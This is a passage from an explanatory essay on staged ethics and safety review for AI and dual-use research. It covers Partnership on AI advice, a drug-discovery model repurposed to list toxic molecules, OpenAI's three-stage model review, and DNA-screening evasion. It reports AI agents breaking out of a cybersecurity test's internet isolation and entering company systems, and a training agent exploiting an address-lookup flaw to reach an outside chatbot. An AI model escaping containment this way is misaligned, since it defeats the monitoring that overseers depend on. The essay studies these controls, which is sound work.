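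The Partnership on AI recommended that conferences make two separate judgements. Ordinary reviewers would assess how well the authors had thought about consequences, much as they assess how well authors know earlier research. If a paper was good enough to accept but seemed risky, a mixed panel of experts would look for a way to publish it, such as by cutting some details, releasing the work in stages, or giving the code only to people they had vetted. Separating the judgements is meant to keep authors honest, because those who expect reviewers to use their list of risks against them will list fewer risks.

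The recommendations also scale the discussion of risks to the size of the advance. Researchers who report a small improvement could cite someone else's account of the risks. This would spare most authors from writing boilerplate, but the Partnership on AI recognized that it might tempt some to play down their contribution. It also accepted that a small improvement can push an already harmful technology past a tipping point, and would leave such cases to the expert panel.

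A less obvious suggestion was that authors should report how much computing they used. Reviewers could then estimate how many other people could afford to repeat the work, which determined how long OpenAI could usefully hold back GPT-2.

The advice came from discussion, not from a trial, and the Partnership on AI listed ways it could go wrong. A published list of misuses might guide malicious readers, and researchers who had completed a review might wrongly believe they had thought of everything. The Partnership also wanted the field to consider an advisory body like the American biosecurity board, preferably without waiting for an event like the anthrax letters.

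### A drug model and toxic molecules

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used machine learning to search for new medicines, and its models predicted toxicity so that chemists could avoid it. A Swiss government laboratory that works on chemical and biological threats invited the company to a conference on how new technology might be misused. To prepare, the company's scientists tested what their software would do if somebody wanted toxic molecules. In under six hours, it listed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including some known chemical weapons and many new molecules. Fabio Urbina, Sean Ekins and two colleagues described the test in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

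These were predictions, and nobody made any of the new molecules. Making a nerve agent also requires skill and closely controlled ingredients. But Urbina and colleagues were disturbed by how little effort the list had taken. They admitted that they had been naive, because in years of work on predicting toxicity they had thought of computers only as a way to improve health. They wanted science students to learn about misuse, companies to have a hotline for alerting the authorities, and more models to be offered through online access that their owners can control. They also pointed out that deleting the molecules would not erase their knowledge of how to find them again.

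The scientists noticed this danger late, when outsiders asked a question that anyone could have asked at the start, before there were any results. The toxicity researchers at Stanford spotted the same possible misuse in their own proposal after reading the example risks on a form. Only the experiment could show how easy the misuse was, but running it created a new hazard. A test like this therefore needs its own review before it starts, covering what the team will record and who will see it.

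### When using a model inside the company became a risk

GPT-2 could not do much harm while it stayed on OpenAI's computers. Models that work for hours as agents can do harm before release, because they run commands, read files and send messages. A review just before release comes too late to prevent some of this harm, and developers have added reviews before their own staff start using the models.

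Google DeepMind made this change before the incidents of 2026. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* already required a safety case, a structured argument that the risks are acceptably low, before the company released a model that had reached certain levels of dangerous ability. In September 2025 the company extended this requirement to large-scale internal use of models that can accelerate or automate AI research. Such a model could speed up or interfere with the development of more dangerous systems even if no one outside the company used it.

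The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had two main thresholds. At "High" the company needed sufficient safeguards before deploying a model, and at "Critical" it needed them during development as well. In July 2026 the company's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, they got around the controls that kept them off the internet, then entered some of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face. The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a release review would not have considered it.

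A less dramatic warning came the same month. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a model trained for long tasks, which a few staff had been using, failed in new ways that the tests before deployment had not caught. The company paused access and built new tests from the failures. In August it also had preliminary evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level in hacking, and it paused some training for two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI now considered its original framework, written mostly in 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own.

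#### Three stages

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes the company's current approach. It divides a model's life into three stages, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before moving to the next.

| Stage | How people use the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in a closed environment | Containment and monitoring |
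| Internal | Staff use it for real work outside that environment | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| External | The public and organisations use it | Alignment, filters and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI does not yet trust alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its developers intend, to prevent harm during research, so it trains its most capable models without an internet connection. It also has groups of its strongest models try to break out, and it monitors everything the models produce. Anyone authorized to order a halt can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds.

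Giving staff access to a model is a large step, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Before that, testers look for specific failures, such as the model getting around security restrictions, and replay records of past programming work to see how the new model behaves. Before public release, the company runs more tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models, and reviews the alerts from the internal stage. It limits some abilities to vetted users, such as security specialists and life scientists.

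An incident in September shows why the research stage can't depend on review alone. An agent in training found a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. A reviewer reading the training plan would have seen a closed network. The monitors detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused its most advanced training and evaluation until 1 October. The 35-second limit starts when somebody gives the order, so it doesn't speed up the decision.

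Company policy has moved faster here than OpenAI's arrangements for complying with the law. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, sets out its risk assessments under a Californian law and the EU's AI Act. These assessments apply to models deployed externally and, only in some cases, internally. They seem not to cover a model that never leaves research, like the one in the July incident.

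### Biology done only on a computer

The July 2026 U.S. biology policy largely exempts purely computational research, so the government can still fund scientists who use software to design new forms of a microbe or toxin. If a proposal includes plans to create or modify a computer-designed agent that would fall under the policy's definitions, all the usual rules apply.

This is reasonable protection against accidents, since a design on a screen cannot infect anyone. It is much weaker against misuse, because one team could publish a design with federal money and another could build it without any. The White House will set up a group of agencies to monitor AI in biology, but Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* points out that the policy does not forbid hazardous projects that use AI. For now, authors and editors decide what becomes public,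 as they do with laboratory results.

Many companies that make DNA to order provide another check by comparing each order with a list of dangerous sequences. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed an open letter asking American lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. But in October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that AI design tools could alter known toxins so that some screening software no longer recognised them. The team worked only on computers and made none of the proteins.

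The researchers told the screening companies and government officials first, and published after the software makers had prepared fixes. The improved software caught, on average, about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The researchers did not publish the designs. A non-profit in Geneva, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, holds the data and code in tiers according to how dangerous they are. Applicants have to explain who they are and why they need the material, and those approved sign an agreement. Access can be opened up if the danger passes.

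*Science* accepted this arrangement. No such institution was available for the bird flu papers in 2012. But someone still has to decide who qualifies, and the arrangement worked partly because the authors volunteered and companies could fix the weakness.

The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, tried controlling the training data instead. In 2025 it openly released Evo 2, a model that can generate stretches of genetic code, after excluding viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data. The model did poorly on such viruses, but other researchers have since shown that further training on viral sequences can restore some of the missing ability. Leaving data out makes misuse harder, but offers limited protection when the model is open and the data are public.

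### Does openness help the defenders?

People who favour open release argue that defenders need the same tools as attackers. Outside researchers need the model itself to check a developer's claims about it properly, and they may find faults that the developer missed. Supporters of open release also argue that secrecy is pointless once several groups have the same ability. The GPT-2 episode supports the arguments about defence and secrecy. OpenAI released the largest model partly to help people build detectors, and withholding it had not stopped others from building similar models.

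But openness helps attackers too. OpenAI admitted that publishing its GPT-2 detector would help people evade it. The most important factor is probably whether defenders can repair the weakness, and how quickly. The companies that screen DNA could update their software within months, so it made sense to tell them first and publish later. Human immunity to a new virus can't be updated like software, so early publication helps defenders much less, though they may still gain time to develop a vaccine.

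Vetted access preserves some of the benefits of openness, but the developer usually chooses whom to vet. Four institutions studied the full GPT-2 before its release, while critics whom OpenAI had not invited had to wait or train a copy.

### Who reviews the developer

A developer that reviews its own release has a financial interest in approving it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can approve or reject its recommendations. A committee of the non-profit's board oversees these decisions. University ethics boards are also internal, but under US federal rules a university cannot approve a study that its board has rejected.

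Some evidence suggests that OpenAI's committee uses its power. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that wants the non-profit to keep control of OpenAI, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. That is better than never objecting. But outsiders learned of these requests because Elon Musk had sued the company, and they still cannot judge whether two was the right number.

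Secrecy makes the problem worse because a company may withhold a model either for safety or to keep it from competitors, and the Partnership on AI noted that outsiders have difficulty telling which.

Outside assessors could help. In November 2026 OpenAI began a pilot in which four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. The company can also end an assessor's invitation, and assessors who hope for another may be slow to criticise it. They are still likely to see things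 that a reader of the company's own report would not, as METR did in its published investigation of the July incident.

### Approving a model that does not exist yet

Some of the danger now arises during training, so it would make sense to review the training plan. In September 2026 OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before anyone continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal. It concedes that AI safety cases are hard to make as rigorous, because each new level of ability brings its own complications.

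Reviewers of a plan have to forecast what the model will be able to do, and these forecasts have been both too high and too low. OpenAI expected more misuse of GPT-2 than it found. AISI judged open internet access acceptable for its tests based on what earlier, weaker models had done.

Testing the model during training reduces the guesswork. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company thought in August that Astra might reach the Critical level, and by 1 September, after more tests, it had concluded that Astra did. A plan can state which test results would halt the training, so that reviewers approve a rule instead of a prediction. The rule can cover only dangers that somebody has thought to test for, and the model that staff tried in July had already been through the company's tests.

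## Reviewing at several points: the designs and their costs

OpenAI can review a model at every stage because it controls the model from the first training run to the release. No single organization controls the depression team's project throughout, and its funder, ethics board and conference normally do not see what the others wrote. Staged review is meant to let later reviewers use what earlier ones recorded. A few versions are already in use on a small scale, and others exist only as proposals.

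### Ethics boards that come back

The simplest change is to have the existing ethics board review a project more than once. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends this for high-risk AI research. The research team would assess the wider effects of its project while designing it, and the board would then review the plan, perhaps with help from a committee that specialises in data. Before publication, the board would review the riskier projects again, consider whether the findings had created new risks, and advise on whether to release the data or code.

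In between, milestones that the team and the board had agreed on for that project, such as taking on a new partner, would trigger interim reviews. The board would also give researchers someone to contact when their aims or methods changed. How closely the board reviewed the work would depend on the risk, the researchers' training, and whether a partner's board had already reviewed it.

The Institute also suggests going back two or three years after publication to see who has used the research and whether the expected harms happened. This would supply the evidence that the studies of Stanford's panel lack. This follow-up is also the easiest stage to cut, because by then the team has its paper and needs nothing from the board.

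Ethics board members are often unpaid volunteers, and the Ada Lovelace Institute concedes that its plan could take several times the hours they now give. It also cites a warning from Ferretti and colleagues, who study the review of big-data research, that overlapping committees could duplicate work and cause confusion.

A late review inside an institution can also end up protecting the institution. In 2020 Google began asking its researchers to clear papers on sensitive topics, such as face analysis, with its legal, policy and public relations teams. In at least three reported cases, the company told authors to "strike a more positive tone". A university has a reputation to protect too, so a board that reviews finished papers would need a rule limiting its review to questions of harm.

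### An ethics submission before the paper

Nishi and colleagues suggest that conferences add an earlier review of their own. Conferences would require an ethics submission while a team can still change its data collection and experiments, and would refuse the full paper of any team that skipped it. The later review would deal with everything else. This would give conferences more influence over the research than they have now, since few authors would risk losing the chance to submit.

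ICLR received about 8,000 papers a year on average between 2021 and 2026, so spending one hour on each early submission would take about 8,000 hours a year, not counting projects that never become papers. Reviewers flagged about 5% of those papers, so most of that time would go to work that raises no concerns.

Teams also often choose a conference late, based on when they finish. Conferences would therefore have to accept one another's early reviews, but they currently do not agree on what an ethics section should contain. Cheating would also be easy, because a machine-learning team can run its experiments over a weekend on rented computers and then file a plan as if it had not run them.

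A conference can simply advise researchers to consider ethics early, as USENIX does in its 2025 ethics guidelines, which also remind authors that sometimes the most ethical choice is not to do the research. This adds no work for reviewers, but nobody checks whether authors follow the advice.

#### Carrying a flag to the next conference

The other idea from Nishi and colleagues seems easier to adopt. Authors who resubmit a flagged paper would confidentially tell the new conference the flag's category and whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then look into the concern. The ordinary reviewers and area chairs would learn nothing about the earlier conference, scores or reviews, so a past rejection would not prejudice them. The new conference could reach a different conclusion.

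Most traced authors at ICLR had left the criticised research unchanged, so a flag that follows the paper would at least make somebody ask about the problem again. But authors have a reason not to disclose a flag, and conferences could rarely detect the omission unless the earlier rejection was public, as ICLR's are. Mistaken flags would also follow papers. The right to dispute a flag helps, but an innocent author would still have to write the explanation each time.

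Language technology conferences are better placed to do this. Their shared reviewing service has its own ethics chairs, and ACL's *ethical review recommendations* describe chairs with a similar role at each conference. A concern raised at the shared service can therefore reach the conference without relying on the author to remember it. Somebody would have to build that connection between rival conferences and decide who may see what.

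### One panel for many institutions

Some researchers have no ethics board to go to, and others have several. *Don't Patch the Researcher, Patch the Game* (2024), by Alexandra Dirksen and colleagues, proposes a network of Federated Ethics Boards to help both. According to *Responsible research* (2025), TU Braunschweig's account of the proposal, a team would send its plan to a central office before running any experiments. The office would assign the plan at random to a panel from one of the member institutions, after taking account of expertise and reliability. The panel would help the team improve the design and then issue a certificate, which the team could show to funders and conferences. Some decisions would go into a public database.

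The random draw is a good idea because a university's own board may want to please a successful colleague or keep the university out of the newspapers, and a panel in another city has less reason to do either. The draw also makes it hard for researchers to shop around for a lenient board. The depression team might get a panel that had already dealt with closed forums.

Such a network could remove duplicate approvals. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that eleven universities relied on the University of Michigan's board and the other eight each gave their own approval, so nine bodies handled one experiment. German medicine has started to move away from this duplication. Since September 2025 the Heidelberg Ethics Committee has accepted another German committee's vote on a study, and researchers need only notify Heidelberg.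 Even this change required the state medical association to amend its professional code.

A network for computer science would cross many more borders. According to TU Braunschweig, Sweden requires approval from national authorities, while researchers elsewhere may have only voluntary guidelines. A Swedish team would presumably still need that approval as well as the certificate.

The certificate also describes a plan, which may change. If the depression team obtained one for public posts and later added the closed forum, a conference reviewer who saw only the certificate might check the study less carefully just when it needed more care. In the earlier model, late reviewers who deferred to an ethics board lost much of the benefit of a second review. Nobody has yet published a trial of this design.

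### Advice from people who run the system

A smaller scheme, the Tor Research Safety Board, has existed for about a decade. Tor is a network that hides its users' internet addresses by passing their traffic through volunteers' computers, called relays. Some users would be in danger if anyone identified them. The board, a group of researchers who study Tor, advises people on how to study the network safely.

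The team answers four questions in writing: what it hopes to learn, what exactly it will do, what risks this creates, and why the benefits outweigh the remaining risks. The board replies with suggestions or says which parts seem too dangerous. It keeps the plan confidential and encourages the team to publish the assessment in its paper, so that conference reviewers come to expect such assessments. It does not approve or forbid anything, and it tells researchers that they may still need review by their own ethics board.

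The advice can be very practical. In one published reply, the Tor Project (2016) told researchers interested in "dark web" communities to be careful if they bought anything there. Some purchases would need legal advice, and paying a seller might amount to financing crime. Payment details could also identify the researchers to criminals, as could a delivery address, which a general ethics board might not have considered.

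The board has no power of its own, but the operators of the Tor network's directory can remove relays that look suspicious, so a researcher who has explained an experiment beforehand is less likely to lose it halfway through. The board can also warn a team about another experiment or a coming change to Tor that would spoil its results. People in the community notice when researchers have not consulted the board. In *Research on the live Tor Network and the Tor Research Safety Board*, a message on a public mailing list, nusenu (2019) asked the operator of a group of relays that looked like a research project whether the board had seen it. Tor's own developers use the board too. Philipp (2019) circulated a draft plan for collecting data on automated requests and asked colleagues to think of risks it did not cover.

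This is probably why the scheme has attracted any plans at all. The public list has only nine cases, from 2016 and 2017, and only four of them include documents. Other cases may be private, so the list is a poor guide to how busy the board has been since 2017.

Tor could have relied on a more general body. In October 2015 its developers discussed an ethics panel that networking researchers had set up, whose members included Nick Feamster, who co-wrote Encore. teor (2015), in *ResearchEthics*, suggested giving that panel Tor's own guidelines, whether or not Tor sent researchers to it. Tor then set up its own board, and the specific advice about relays and shipping addresses suggests that this was sensible. But a board like Tor's needs a system with somebody in charge, such as the Linux kernel or a single forum with moderators. The depression team's public posts come from thousands of people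 who have never met and have nobody in charge of them.

### Accepting a paper before the results exist

Some journals decide whether to publish a study before anyone knows the results. In a Registered Report, a format that the journal *Cortex* introduced in 2013, authors submit their question, methods and planned analysis. Reviewers can ask for changes, and the editor can then promise to publish the paper whatever the results. After the study, the reviewers check that the authors followed their plan and drew reasonable conclusions. Pre-registration is a lighter version, in which researchers deposit a dated plan in a public registry and nobody has to review it.

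Reviewing studies before their results exist changes what journals print. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. Some of this gap may come from researchers choosing the format for ideas they already doubted, since many of the 71 were replications. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) found a similar pattern in 55 large heart-disease trials funded by the US government. A significant benefit appeared in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 and 2 of the 25 published later. The later investigators had to register their main outcome in advance, but ordinary treatment had also improved by then, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit.

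Neither study measured ethics, but the format could help with it in two ways. First, reviewers see the plan while it can still change, and the authors badly want the promise of publication. Second, that promise removes some of the pressure to keep bad choices. If the depression team had already been promised publication, the doctoral student would have less need to use the closed forum's messages to get a better score.

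The same promise becomes a problem when a result is dangerous. If the mousepox team had submitted its experiment as a Registered Report, the journal would have agreed to publish a seemingly harmless pest-control study and then received instructions for defeating a vaccine. A journal that adopts the format for risky fields needs an exception to its promise, and authors should see that exception before they start. It would have to be narrow, because authors will not trust the promise if they suspect that editors could use the exception to reject boring results.

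Journals usually ask authors to confirm that they already have ethical approval, so if reviewers then improve the method, the team may have to go back to its ethics board. In AI, delay is probably the greater obstacle. A NeurIPS workshop tried the format in 2020, accepting proposals before the experiments were run, but few teams in a fast-moving field want to wait months for permission to start. Hantke and colleagues note that security researchers have suggested pre-registration for their field as well.

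### A social scientist in the laboratory

All of these designs send documents to reviewers. Erik Fisher, who studies science policy, went to the laboratory instead. In the 2000s he joined a nanotechnology group at the University of Colorado as an "embedded humanist", attending its meetings and talking regularly with the engineers about their choices. He later led a project that placed doctoral students in about twenty laboratories in several countries, usually for twelve weeks each.

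When a researcher had a decision to make, the visitor and the researcher used a simple set of prompts to write down the opportunity or problem, the relevant considerations, the alternatives, and the likely outcomes. They returned to these notes a week later. The researcher made the decision, and nothing went to a committee. Fisher and his colleagues reported that some scientists changed experimental set-ups or safety practices after these conversations, and that others became more aware of the values behind their choices.

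For the depression team, such a visitor would be present during the experiments, the stage outsiders see least. When the model began to identify people who had never mentioned their mood, the visitor would ask about it that week. But the visitor needs the laboratory's permission to be there, may come to share its enthusiasm, and has no power to stop anything. The evidence for this design comes largely from people who took part in it. For example, Fisher wrote up some of the Colorado work with the laboratory's director. Laboratories that welcome an ethicist are also unlikely to be typical.

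It also takes too much time to be a routine check. Twelve weeks on each of 1,000 projects would occupy more than 200 people all year. It makes more sense for a few large projects whose dangers are hard to predict.

### Who would use early review

Nearly everybody agrees that early advice is better, but people do not always use it when it is available. Two senior researchers told Hantke and colleagues about a service that let authors bring ethical questions about their papers to a committee but closed because few people used it. One explanation they gave was that the papers most in need of a committee may come from authors who have not thought much about ethics and so would see no reason to ask.

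Three of the junior researchers in the same study wanted to consult conference ethics committees about ideas at an early stage, but at least four of the senior ones said the committees did not have the capacity. It seems odd that a service could close because too few people used it while its organisers fear being overrun. The juniors may never have heard of it. It may also be that a voluntary service would attract only a few careful people, and that the seniors were imagining a mandatory one.

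It is also unclear from the interviews how much extra review the field would accept. Participants mostly liked the idea of a single ethics committee for all four leading security conferences, rating it 4 out of 5 on average, but the interviewers had told them to ignore feasibility. When they discussed practicalities, they raised tight timetables, the difficulty of finding people, and the question of who would pay. Submissions to these conferences have more than doubled since 2020. Several participants preferred a joint body that would set principles and leave the cases to each conference.

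Requirements bring researchers to ethics review. Bielefeld University's *Guidance for applicants* (2024) says that its researchers have no duty to apply to the ethics board, but often do because a funder or publisher demands a review. Stanford's panel gets its proposals in a similar way, by holding back grant money until they are reviewed. Early review therefore needs to be a condition of something researchers already want. Conferences can also impose that condition, but their review comes too late unless they move it earlier.

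### The depression project, reviewed twice

Suppose the invented team works under a two-stage system, in which everyone completes a short self-assessment and only the riskier projects get a full review. KonsortSWD, a German consortium for social science data, reproduces similar advice for researchers. Under this advice, researchers assess their own project, discuss any doubts with colleagues, and go to a committee if reasonable doubt remains. They also keep a written record to attach to funding applications.

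It is better for the form to ask about facts, such as whether the team will send anything to people or systems that have not agreed to receive it. Both the Linux study and Encore would have had to answer yes. If the form had asked "Does your study have human subjects?", the Minnesota team would have ticked "no" and proceeded without further review. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Research Ethics Review* (2023), by Reidsma, van der Ham and Continella, offers self-assessment questions for security research that boards could adapt. The depression team would answer yes to a question about inferring people's health, and two reviewers would read its plan.

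The reviewers approve the study on public posts, ask the team to leave out minors, and accept its plan to share the model with two clinics. They then write a record of about a page that lists the data sources, the harms they and the team considered, the team's promises, and the questions nobody could answer yet. The open questions are there for the next reviewer, who would learn little from an approval alone. The record also names three events that would require a second review.

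The first is a new data source. When the team wants to add the closed forum, it must write to the reviewers before it copies any messages. The forum's members haven't lost anything yet, so the reviewers can still protect them completely. The reviewers might ask the team to get the moderators' permission, which the Zurich researchers never did, and refuse the request if the moderators say no.

The second is an unexpected ability, which is hard to define because a team pleased with a result can easily persuade itself that it expected the result. So the first reviewers set a test. The team will try the model on people whose posts never mention their mood, and report back if its score for identifying depression in them exceeds an agreed threshold. When it does, the reviewers cannot undo the discovery, but they can ask the team not to share the model outside the clinics until the team has worked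 out who else would want it.

The third is a change in the release plan. For example, a conference's rules on sharing might lead the team to consider putting the model online for everyone. The reviewers have to hear of this before the upload and answer quickly, say within ten working days, because a team with a deadline will not wait a month.

All three depend on the team's honesty, so the record should go to the conference with the paper. An ethics reviewer there can compare the paper with the record in a few minutes. A mention of "an online forum" in the paper would normally raise no suspicion, but if the record promises only public posts, the reviewer would have reason to ask whether the forum was public. Two of the senior researchers Hantke and colleagues interviewed thought that submitting ethics board documents with papers might reduce the questions committees have to ask later.

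The record should be confidential, and a conference should not count an honestly reported risk against the authors.

### Reviewer hours for 1,000 projects

Nobody has published the hours for a scheme like this, so the figures here are assumptions. A full first review takes two people three hours each, including a reply to the team. A second review takes them two hours each because they have the record. With triage, one person spends 15 minutes on each self-assessment and sends 150 of the 1,000 projects to full review, about three times the share that ICLR's reviewers flagged. Those 150 also get a second review, which a trigger can bring forward. Another 25 projects look harmless at first and later hit a trigger. Each of these takes six hours to review because nobody has examined it closely before. Somebody also spends 15 minutes comparing each finished paper with its record.

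| Task | Everyone gets two full reviews | With triage |
|---|---|---|
| Screening the self-assessment | – | 250 hours |
| First review | 6,000 hours | 900 hours |
| Second review | 4,000 hours | 600 hours |
| Review after a trigger, for projects first judged harmless | – | 150 hours |
| Comparing the paper with the record | Part of the second review | 250 hours |
| Total | 10,000 hours | 2,150 hours |

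If each volunteer gives 20 hours a year, the full scheme needs 500 volunteers and the triaged one about 108. Two-stage triage takes far fewer hours than a single early review of every project, which would take 6,000. The triaged total depends most on how readily screeners send projects to full review. If they sent half, it would rise to about 5,600 hours.

These totals leave out the researchers' time. The impact form that Deng and colleagues tested took 81 minutes on average, or 1,350 hours for 1,000 projects. A shorter form would take less time, but researchers would probably identify fewer risks with it.

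Triage also lets some harmful projects through. In the earlier model, with 20 harmful projects in 1,000, two independent reviews averted about 54% of the harm when a fifth of it came before submission. If five of the 20 look harmless on the form and never trigger a full review, while the other 15 get the full benefit of both reviews, the total falls to about 40%. Triage then averts a quarter less harm but takes only a little over a fifth of the hours. That looks like a good trade-off unless one of the five starts an epidemic, so work with dangerous pathogens should skip the screening and go straight to full review.

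One participant in the security study suggested having the ethics committee read a random sample of the papers that nobody had flagged. Here, fully reviewing 100 of the 850 screened-out projects would take another 600 hours. If five of the 850 were harmful, the sample would include a harmful project less than half the time, and early reviewers who catch 40% of harmful projects would probably miss it. Random checks might make people fill in the form more carefully, but measuring how much the screening misses would take many years of checks.
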